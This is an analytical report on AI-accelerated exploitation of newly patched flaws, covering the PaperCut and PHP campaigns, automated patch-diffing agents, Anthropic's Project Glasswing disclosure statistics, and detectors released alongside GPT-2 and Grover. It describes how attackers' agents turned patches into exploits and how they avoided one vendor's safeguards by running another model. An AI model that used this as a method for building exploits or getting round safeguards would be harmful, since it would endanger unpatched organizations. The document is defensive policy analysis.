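That is a large improvement, but it still leaves attackers enough time. The six versions that GLM 5.3 compromised came out in less than six weeks, so Mozilla was already releasing about once a week. Each time, the public source code contained fixes that the new version lacked. An attacker who started on release day and needed 12 to 48 hours would still have had five days or more before the next version. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would remove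 this head start, though users would still have to restart the browser.

Brumley and colleagues suggested other remedies in 2008. One was to hide the important change among many others. This looks less promising now, because GPT-5.6 triggered 88% of the flaws in the test by Wijayadi and colleagues, even though the fixes came with a median of about 1,000 changed lines. Another remedy was to send everyone an encrypted patch and release the key later, so that nobody could study the patch before others could install it. That could still work for closed software, but it would delay protection for people already under attack, and computers that were offline when the key came out would remain exposed.

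Defenders can use the same models to identify dangerous flaws. Wijayadi and colleagues suggest using them to examine software whose source code is unavailable, decide which patches to install first and test whether existing protections work. Microsoft, for example, could have a model try to exploit each flaw before publishing its rating. At about $2,000 per Windows exploit, this would be cheap for Microsoft, and millions of Windows owners could use the improved ratings. Attackers could read them too, but those with a capable model could learn much the same from their own tests.

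## Attacks in 2026 on newly fixed flaws

Since August 2026, investigators have described real attackers using AI to turn patches into exploits, as researchers did in the controlled tests. The best-documented case is a campaign against PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing.

### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut published emergency patches on August 27 for two flaws that together let an outsider run programs on a PaperCut server. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws by then, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*.

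GreyNoise, a security company that runs decoy systems to study attackers, reconstructed the activity of one attacker, probably a Russian speaker. The attacker had been targeting other companies' products from the same internet address since early July, but did not start on PaperCut until four days after the patch.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 27 | PaperCut publishes its advisory |
| August 31, 14:44 | The attacker sets up an empty workspace and downloads the advisory and the versions from before and after the patch |
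| August 31, 15:54 | The attacker's AI agents compare the two versions and develop exploits |
| August 31, 18:39 | They break into the first real victim, in Australia |
| August 31, 21:00 | They have full control of that victim's network |
| September 1, 08:30 | The main campaign begins, reaching 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| September 1, 23:12 | The attacker has broken into more than 223 servers |
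| September 2, 15:45 | The last recorded break-in brings the total to at least 440 servers |

The attacker first broke in 3 hours and 55 minutes after setting up the workspace, which is about what we would expect from the controlled tests. The attacker used hundreds of agents running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside Codex, OpenAI's agent software. Because the agents did not use OpenAI's models, the safeguards on those models could not stop the attack. PaperCut was probably an easier target than a browser or the Windows kernel, so the campaign does not show that DeepSeek's model could match Claude Mythos Preview in those tests.

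A second security company found the attacker's working files in a folder left open to the internet. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes notes in which an AI assistant recorded how it compared the patched and unpatched versions, what it tested in a private lab and what it planned to do next. The assistant also noted that a person had interrupted a long scan. GreyNoise told SC Media that the agents did the overwhelming majority of the tasks on their own, with a handful of apparent human interruptions.

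Blackpoint concluded that AI mainly saved the attacker labor and did not supply a new technique. The files support this. One from September 1 groups 291 failed attempts by cause, so that the next version of the attack program could address each problem separately. The number of compromised servers then roughly doubled within a day. Some of the increase came from new targets, but retries probably account for much of it. A person could also have sorted the failures, but few criminals would have done that much work to compromise a school's print server.

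GreyNoise could name 395 of the organizations whose servers were among the 440, and they were in 48 countries. The United States had 98 victims and the United Kingdom 59. Nearly half of the 440 servers (204) were in education, probably because many PaperCut customers are. The attacker collected login credentials from 280 victims but gained full control of the network at only 12 organizations.

Ordinary security partly explains that low number. A firewall run by the internet company Cloudflare stopped at least one attack, for example, and some of the networks the attacker took over still had Windows flaws from 2021. But GreyNoise also found that the attacker had not yet followed up on every break-in, so the 12 cases are a count as of its last observation, and the other 383 organizations had not necessarily kept the attacker out. Where the agents did gain full control, they took between 5 and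 144 minutes.

Most victims had not been especially slow to patch. The advisory came out on a Thursday and the main campaign began the following Tuesday morning, so owners had two full working days, or one in England, where Monday was a public holiday. In the fastest-patching case of the earlier worked example, half of the owners who ever patch do so within five days. At that rate, just over half of all systems would still have been unpatched when the campaign began.

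The agents took less than four hours to produce a working attack, but the attacker waited four days after the patch to start them. If the attacker had started them on the day of the patch, owners would have had almost no time to install it.

### The PHP flaws that leaked before their patch

In October, the first attempts to exploit flaws in PHP came before there was a patch to study. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites whose server language is known. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) summarizes the account of the timing that Amazon's researchers published.

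Two security companies, Calif and Wiz, found the PHP flaws in August with help from an OpenAI project. The flaws affected every PHP version released in the past decade, and an attacker could use them to take over a web server. The PHP Foundation planned to publish patches on October 21, but an anonymous user posted some of the details on the Hacker News forum on October 20. Organizations including French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could install the patches.

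Amazon then found that one of its decoy servers had recorded an attempt to use the flaws on October 17, three days before the leak. Amazon could not tell whether the attacker had discovered the flaws independently or learned about them from someone who knew. Several more attackers apparently tried from about 2 a.m. GMT on October 21, twelve hours before the scheduled release. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that OffSeq's own decoys received their first suspicious request about 16 hours before the patch. None of these attempts proves that anyone broke into a real system early, because Amazon did not know whether the ones it saw would have worked, and OffSeq's decoys only record attempts.

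Attempts rose sharply once the patches were out. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, reported thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours. Based on those round figures, the hourly rate rose at least 13-fold and perhaps more than 1,000-fold. The counts are a poor guide to the number of attackers, since one person can send many requests. OffSeq traced all the attempts it recorded in the first 48 hours to nine internet addresses.

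It is also unclear how much of the rise came from the patch itself, because researchers published exploit code within hours and the leak had already made the flaws well known. Most of the code was probably of little use. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that hundreds of supposed PHP exploits appeared within days, but that most did not work and AI had probably written them.

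Defenders had difficulty even after patches were released. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) describes how server operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to confirm it was installed. PHP issued official patches only for version 8.2 and later, but many servers run older versions (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026). CISA gave federal agencies until October 29 to patch (Trent, *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, 2026), eight days after the release.

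By then an attacker with suspected links to China had used the flaws. The news site The Hacker News (not the forum where the details leaked) reports in *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) that the security company Dream observed the attack on October 25, four days after the patch. The attacker took over 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, three of them in an environment affiliated with the US government. All were firewalls from one manufacturer, running a version of PHP too old to receive an official patch. Their owners depended on the manufacturer for a fix, much as the NHS depended on the makers of its scanners during WannaCry.

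Dream found Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, installed on the attacker's systems, along with an attack tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. The style of the attacker's code also suggested AI help. AI probably sped up the work, but this evidence does not show that the attacker needed it. The exploit did not copy any public one, so the attacker did not simply wait for researchers to publish theirs.

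### Attackers who watch for patches

The PaperCut attacker chose a target after reading a public advisory. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a system that looks for patches by itself. According to Otto, the system's AI agents continually compare versions of widely used software from before and after each patch. They then work out the flaw it fixed, write an exploit and use it.

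Google believes this was the first cyberattack with no human involved at any stage. Comments in the code were in Russian, and data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

Such a system especially undermines the silent fixes that Rescorla considered. Vendors could more reasonably hope that nobody would notice a silent fix when a specialist had to decide which updates deserved attention. Agents can check every update, including those with no advisory. They will examine many harmless changes, but that matters less if each check takes little effort.

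AI was already affecting more than a few unusual attacks by the end of September. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit flaws. VulnCheck had found no surge in early exploitation, but its figures end in June, two months before the PaperCut campaign. Both findings could be right if attackers' methods changed over the summer.

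The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attacks had become faster and cheaper but were not new in kind. This agrees with Blackpoint's reading of the PaperCut files, and it means familiar protections still work when they are in place in time. Cheaper attacks could still change who gets attacked. Mosk suggested that attackers leave most disclosed flaws alone because their capacity is limited. If agents supply that capacity, attackers can pursue flaws and victims that used to be too much trouble. PaperCut's victims included many schools, which fits this idea but isn't strong evidence for it, since earlier intrusions through PaperCut had already led to extortion.

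### Rumors and private embargoes

Coordinated disclosure usually relies on an embargo, under which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet until the fix is ready. This group often includes people outside the project, such as those who distribute the software or run large services that use it, and any of them might reveal the flaw early.

A vague remark that part of a large program had a serious flaw used to do little damage, because finding the flaw still took skill and often weeks of work. But in the case Madhavapeddy reported in August 2026, a rough idea of the topic was enough for his AI agents to find the flaw. He wrote, in a passage that Schneier quotes, that he could have been exploiting it "well before the public patch was available". The programmer Simon Willison took this to mean that AI agents now find flaws too quickly for the embargo practices of open-source projects.

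An agent can learn from a rumor that a flaw exists and roughly where to look, which is much of what it could learn from a patch. If the code is open source, the agent can search it, and running the agent again costs little. Owners can do much less with the rumor because they have no patch to install. They can only wait or switch something off, as the organizations that closed their websites in October did.

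This makes long embargoes riskier. As an invented example, suppose 50 people know about a flaw and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of letting something slip. The chance of at least one slip is about 26% over 60 days and about 5% over 10 days. If a vague hint now counts as a slip, each person's daily chance is higher. Telling fewer people reduces the risk but leaves fewer distributors ready to deliver the fix. A shorter embargo also reduces it, but leaves less time to test the fix.

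Madhavapeddy's agents may have found an unusually easy flaw. The PHP leak offers some support for his conclusion, since attempts appeared within about a day of it. But that leak included actual details, and the October 17 attempt came before the leak. Agents may also find flaws without any hint, in which case an embargo fails for a different reason.

The PHP embargo did not fail completely either. It lasted about two months, and the earliest sign of an attacker that Amazon found came only four days before it ended. When the details leaked, the maintainers were one day away from releasing a fix. Publishing in August would have left a large share of the world's websites exposed with no patch. An embargo can be worth having even if it leaks, provided that the people who know about the flaw use the time well and can release the fix early.

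According to a reader's comment on Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy proposes developing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously, and having the networks that carry traffic to websites block attacks before owners have patched. Many open-source projects value working in public, which conflicts with developing fixes in private. Blocking attacks in the network is faster than patching thousands of servers, but it protects only the servers behind those networks.

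### Whether withholding the patches would have helped

All of these attackers exploited systems that had not yet received a fix, but that does not mean PaperCut or the PHP Foundation should have withheld one.

Some attackers already had a working exploit for the PaperCut flaw when the patch came out, so the chance of rediscovery, which Rescorla calls *p*, was 1. Withholding the patch would have left those attackers' existing and future victims without a remedy. It would probably only have delayed the larger wave of attacks, since PaperCut would have had to release a fix eventually.

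The attacker who broke into 440 servers seems to have had no PaperCut exploit on the morning of August 31 and got one by studying the patch, so the release probably did bring that attack forward. If the earlier attackers were hitting only a few organizations, delaying the release by some weeks could have reduced the number of victims during those weeks. But PaperCut could hardly have counted on that. Any of the earlier attackers could have expanded their operations or sold the exploit, and without the patch, owners could have protected themselves only by disconnecting the server.

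The evidence that attackers already knew about the PHP flaws is weaker, because it consists of one attempt that may not have worked. Still, once the details had leaked, holding back the patch would have helped only the attackers. It is harder to say whether the finders should have chosen in August to keep the flaws secret indefinitely. They had help from an AI company's project, and attackers can also use AI to search the same public code.

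Other figures from Google suggest that attackers increasingly find flaws without waiting for a patch. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. A single month could be a fluke, and better detection would also raise the count. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes a zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI and planned to use widely. If the trend is real, Rescorla's estimate of the chance of rediscovery is now too low.

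The system that watches for patches is the most likely case of patches causing harm, because its agents start from the fix. But without patches, attackers could have their agents search unpatched programs instead. In the small comparison by Wijayadi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 still exploited some flaws without the patched program, though fewer than with it. Withholding patches would probably slow such attackers down, but it would leave every system vulnerable to those who succeeded.

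Incident reports are also a biased sample, because investigators write about attacks that had victims. They know so much about the PaperCut campaign partly because the attacker left a folder open. A school that installed the patch and had no incident goes unreported. An estimate of the patch's net effect would have to count such cases, as well as the people the earlier attackers would have reached if the flaws had stayed open.

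## Giving defenders the capability first

Many owners of PaperCut and PHP servers had only a few days to install a patch before attacks began, and some had no time. Defender-first access could give defenders more time by letting a chosen group find and fix flaws while most attackers still have weaker models. The best-documented trial is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on April 7, 2026.

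### The case for unequal access

In May 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed "differential access" in *Asymmetry by Design*. Developers would encourage wide use of the safest capabilities, check who is asking for riskier ones, and give the most dangerous only to a few trusted defenders.

Project Glasswing is close to the strictest approach. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, argued that many AI companies would soon have models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, and that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. If so, withholding the model from everyone would leave defenders unprepared when attackers got a similar one. The argument assumes counterfactual possession, meaning that attackers will soon have the capability whatever Anthropic does.

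For a head start to work, defenders must also find the flaws that attackers would have found, and owners must install the fixes before attackers get a comparable model. If owners are too slow, the extra patches could even help attackers.

Other programs admit more people. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, loosens restrictions on security work for people who verify their identity. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does much the same for security professionals. These programs can reach small security teams that would never become Glasswing partners, but an identity check is a weaker filter than choosing each partner. An attacker could register under an alias, as someone did with Rapid7.

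### From candidates to patches

Glasswing's first 50 or so partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners. The first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May 22. Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier release with Claude Opus 4.6.

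Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, but they can follow Anthropic's own scans of open-source software more closely because Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. By November 2, its models had produced 37,966 candidates, which are distinct crashes or suspected flaws before anyone has checked them. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, 1,862 of them after an outside review. The other 3,225 had no outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports and patched 629 flaws.

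Many reports skipped the outside review, and some maintainers patched a flaw without replying, so each of these numbers is not simply a subset of the one before it. The firms had also confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic had reported after review. Some of these were already known, but Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many others.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for May 22, which allow a comparison:

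| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week while the number of reports grew by about 150 a week. At that rate they would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic sent nothing more. (They won't patch all of them, since some findings don't matter enough to fix.)

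In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within their 90-day disclosure period, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. By November, 164 days later, the first reason no longer applied to the reports from May. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by May 22, they would cover only 39% of those reports. The true share is probably much lower, because some of the patches must have fixed flaws reported later. Unannounced fixes and any duplicates in the May total would raise it.

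Anthropic also wrote in May that a serious flaw took an average of two weeks to patch. The program was then about six weeks old, so that average could include only flaws that maintainers had fixed quickly.

Maintainers seem to have started with the most dangerous flaws. By May 22 they had patched 75 of the 530 that Anthropic classed as high or critical severity (14%), compared with 22 of the other 1,066 reports (2%). The low overall rate therefore partly reflects sensible priorities, though 14% is still low for serious flaws.

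A flaw may remain on most computers even after it has been patched. Anthropic notes that patching a flaw "upstream", in the original project, does not guarantee that many people have installed the patch. The dashboard describes the 629 fixes as released, but under the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a patch need only have "landed" to count. If that means developers have added the patch to the public source code, attackers may be able to read some of the fixes before users can install them.

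### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck reached a much harsher verdict than Anthropic in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added almost 12,000 candidates since then. VulnCheck also found 442 entries in the CVE list that credited Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attacks on only two of them. It cited the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who said that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic did not describe vulnerabilities.

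The figure of 217 fixes comes from a ledger of individual findings, while the 629 comes from the dashboard. Until a finding's disclosure period ends, its ledger entry contains little more than a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details. Anyone can later use the hash to check that Anthropic had the finding, but attackers can't work out the flaw from it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a reply on the German site KIberblick, explains that the 217 are those among the 629 that the ledger marks as fixed.

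The trend, like the total, depends on which record is used. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, quotes VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity as saying that fixes had stalled. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard in September. The dashboard total therefore rose by 208 while the ledger total rose by 15, so fixing was slow but had not stalled. Garrity's complaint that the two records don't match is fair, and it is not clear why Anthropic hadn't marked the other 412 as fixed in the ledger.

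VulnCheck also cited the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that findings wait so long that other people discover them first. Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings are the same flaw, so the number is weak evidence that outsiders found them. The duplicates did waste effort, since Anthropic had already reported many of them and maintainers sometimes received the same flaw more than once. Garrity's count of 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them is better evidence of independent discovery. If other researchers can find these flaws, attackers may be able to as well.

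Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's 94.2% rate of confirmed findings covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms reviewed, and that it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. Anthropic also gave priority to the candidates that looked most serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Claude's severity ratings look less reliable. Among findings that both had rated, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers classed 51.3% that way.

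Attackers exploited only two of the 442 flaws, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that the findings are of little use to them. It could also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the program. The number is not unusually low, either. Attackers had used about 0.9% of the flaws published in 2025, and at that rate we would expect them to use about four of 442. They would use two or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance.

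Finally, most of the partners' work is missing from both records. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one release exceed the 217 that VulnCheck counted for the whole program. Cornelißen points out that the ledger doesn't include the fixes Microsoft or Cisco makes to its own products using the model. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its article by promoting its products. That is a reason to check VulnCheck's interpretation, but the individual figures are accurate.

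Much of the dispute comes from dividing by the wrong number. Different claims need different denominators:

| Claim | Suitable figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much of what the models flagged had maintainers patched? | 629 of 37,966 candidates | 1.7% |
| How much of what they received had maintainers patched? | 629 of 5,087 reports | 12% |
| How often did reviewers confirm a finding? | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | 94% |
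| How often did attackers use a published flaw? | 2 of 442 CVE entries | 0.5% |

The 1.7% figure measures the whole process from scan to patch. Maintainers had not heard about most of the candidates, so 12% is a better measure of their response. None of these figures measures how many computers became safer.

### What maintainers receive

In October, curl's maintainers enrolled in OSS Scanner, a free service through which Anthropic scans open-source projects and sends the results without human review. On November 5, they received 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers have now assessed all 45. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

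So the maintainers decided that 40 of the 45 reports did not describe vulnerabilities, a higher proportion than in the interim count that VulnCheck cited. But 41 of the 45 identified a real problem in the code, and Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity and the other as medium. Stenberg, who leads the project, concluded that the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The curl team had also recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, which accounts for some of the rejections.

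The reports created considerable work for a modest gain in security. Stenberg complained that they were much too long and that people usually had to write the fix themselves. No user had ever run into most of the problems. Two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs were still open, and Stenberg was wondering whether curl should stay in the program if later reports were as trivial.

Anthropic's own test gave a much better result. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that penetration testers examined 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. An engineer at OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, said the reports were as good as those from people,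 and sometimes better.

These results don't contradict each other. The testers looked at the most serious findings across 48 projects, while curl received minor findings about a single program. The testers also had to decide whether a flaw was real, whereas maintainers have to decide whether it matters to their users.

Curl was receiving so many reports that since October 26 it has accepted those of low and medium severity only in public, Cornelißen writes. Stenberg posted all 45 findings on GitHub, where other people could help assess and fix them, but attackers could also read them before any fix existed. The danger was probably small for flaws this minor, but it would grow if overloaded projects also published serious flaws before fixing them, or rated a serious flaw as minor by mistake.

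### Checking reports before sending them

GitHub and Microsoft tried to take more of this work off maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which the two companies scanned code with MDASH, a Microsoft system that uses several AI models. They reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

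That is still an average of more than 16 reports per project, so the maintainers had plenty to do. But they did not have to sort through the thousands of findings that GitHub and Microsoft had discarded. Someone still has to check the findings, though, and six projects are few compared with the 680 that Anthropic has contacted. A strict filter may also discard real flaws that an attacker with a similar model could find.

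Cornelißen runs a smaller scanning program that checks each finding and attaches reproducible evidence before reporting it. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Anthropic averages 7.5 reports per project, slightly fewer than Cornelißen's eight, so the number of reports per project can't explain why maintainers have fixed so few of Anthropic's. Better checking may explain the difference, as Cornelißen believes, but those 15 projects may also have had more time or simpler flaws.

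Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives the opposite rationale for OSS Scanner. By October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Sending raw findings gets serious flaws to maintainers sooner but gives them more work. That makes sense for a project with spare staff, but it could delay important fixes at a project that is already behind.

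### How long the head start lasts

The value of early access depends on when attackers get a comparable model, especially an open-weight one. AISI estimated that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind closed ones, and it describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. By that estimate, a head start that began with Glasswing would have ended between early August and early November 2026.

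Other tests found similar lags. CAISI, a US government testing center, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this open-weight model, released in June, was about as capable on cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM 5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

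But these comparisons are with models older than Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 came out in August, so its lag puts it at about the level of the best closed models in early 2026. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. In July the British and American institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It did better than GLM 5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Open-weight models may therefore take longer than seven months to match everything Mythos Preview can do.

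Attackers don't need to match everything, though. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox used GLM 5.3, which anyone could download about four months after Glasswing began. The cost of preparing such attacks would deter many criminals but not a government. A reasonable estimate of defenders' head start against well-funded attackers is therefore about four months for some kinds of attack and seven months or more for the hardest. The head start may be shorter if attackers can get around the safeguards on a closed model such as GPT-5.5.

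Defenders also have to keep up with newer models. The best models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved a much harder simulation in every completed run (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). Software that partners scanned in April may still contain flaws that only these later models can find. Early access to each new model gives defenders another head start, though it also means more vulnerability reports for maintainers to handle.

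In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) expects the number of reported vulnerabilities to rise for a long time before it levels off. If the number rises because defenders are finding most of the serious flaws, attackers will have fewer left to find. But if programmers add new flaws as fast as defenders remove old ones, a single head start will help defenders much less.

### Finding, fixing or installing

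For open-source projects, the first bottleneck is now checking candidate flaws, and the next is fixing them. Finding flaws no longer holds defenders back. By November, roughly 28,000 of Anthropic's candidate flaws had neither gone through outside review nor reached a maintainer. If Anthropic reported every candidate tomorrow, the backlog would move to the maintainers, some of whom asked the company in May to slow down.

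Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. Anthropic's Claude Security tool lets business customers scan their code with a publicly available model and generate possible fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as open-source maintainers patched in Anthropic's program in about seven months. The customers' vulnerabilities may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic plausibly attributes much of the difference to staffing, since a company can assign its own employees, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

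Money can ease this problem if it pays for the right work. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, including patching, according to TNW (2026). Credits can pay for AI to write and test fixes, but maintainers still have to find time to review those fixes.

A deadline is another way to speed up fixes. Until the end of 2026, Anthropic generally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic may allow another 14 days if a fix is under way. Once a patch is out, it will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details.

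The deadline model by Arora, Telang and Xu fits a software company with money and staff better than a volunteer with 40 other reports to read. For volunteers, shorter deadlines may mostly lead to more flaws being published without a patch. Anthropic's promise to agree on a manageable pace with each project could prevent this, but only by leaving more flaws unreported. The 30-day wait after a patch will protect users less now that AI agents can study the patch itself.

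For a large vendor's products, installation is the more likely bottleneck. Moody's reported a median of 87 days to install a patch for an exploited flaw. If a vendor's customers match that median, the vendor has to find the flaw and release the fix within about 35 days to protect half of them before a four-month head start ends. With a seven-month head start, it has about 127 days. A company that repairs its own online service can use almost the whole head start to find and fix flaws.

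### Who is left out

Glasswing's partners must meet security requirements before they get access. This helps keep the model away from attackers, but it also excludes organizations with weak security, which may need help the most. Hospitals and schools can benefit indirectly when a partner fixes software they use, if they install the fix. They don't get this benefit for products whose makers are not in the program.

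OSS Scanner reaches further but is also selective. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a service for established open-source projects that are important to security and can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. New projects usually don't qualify. A project with thousands of users and one overworked volunteer could therefore be an attractive target but be excluded because it can't keep up with the reports.

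Makers of small commercial products can't use a service for open-source projects and are unlikely to be chosen as Glasswing partners, so they may have to pay for scans with a publicly available model. Such models already find many flaws, but these companies won't have the same head start as Microsoft or Google.

Anthropic could admit more of these organizations, but each new participant would add another way for access to leak. It would be safer for Anthropic or another trusted group to run the scans and send the organizations only checked findings with proposed fixes, as GitHub and Microsoft did for six projects. The organizations would get much of the benefit without access to the model, but they would still need someone to review and release the fixes.

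## Detectors and safeguards released with AI models

Project Glasswing dealt with flaws that maintainers can fix, but much misuse of AI doesn't depend on such flaws. For example, someone who publishes a thousand machine-written news stories relies on readers trusting fluent text, which a patch can't change. Some developers have therefore released a generator (a model that produces text, images or sound) together with a detector, a hidden mark in its output or a safeguard.

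### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the smallest version in February, the next in May, the third in August and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's account of this "staged release".

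OpenAI used the nine months to study the risks, partly through agreements with four outside institutions. Researchers at Cornell University picked the most readable articles from the two largest versions and found that people rated them about as credible as real New York Times articles. In May, OpenAI published text samples from all four versions so others could start training detectors before it released the two largest.

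OpenAI's first detector was a simple program that classified text by the words and pairs of words it contained. On text generated without restrictions on GPT-2's word choice, it was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of the model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would have scored 50%. A later detector, built on a language model called RoBERTa, reached about 95% for the largest version, and OpenAI released the two together in November.

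The 95% figure depended on the length of the text and the settings used to generate it. Accuracy passed 90% only for texts of about 70 words or more. Some detectors trained on GPT-2 text generated under one setting did no better than guessing when the setting changed, although training on more varied text largely solved this problem. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that attackers could use the published detector to evade detection, but they released it to help research.

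OpenAI also monitored public forums for signs of misuse. It found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no significant attempt to carry it out. The people involved seemed to have little technical skill. Governments and organized criminals would have been much harder to observe.

### Grover and the case for releasing a generator

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a disinformation generator that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built to study the threat. Grover could write a whole news article, including the headline and the authors' names. When it rewrote articles from propaganda websites, readers' average rating of their trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

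Zellers and colleagues then turned Grover into a detector. After training on 5,000 of Grover's articles, it could distinguish Grover's writing from human-written news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. They concluded that Grover itself was the best defense against Grover, and that developers should therefore release strong generators.

Part of Grover's advantage came from its size. The detector that scored 92% had 1.5 billion parameters, several times as many as any rival. The detailed results allow a fairer comparison:

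| Detector | Text from Grover with 1.5 billion parameters | 355 million | 124 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover, 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| Grover, 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT, 340 million | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |

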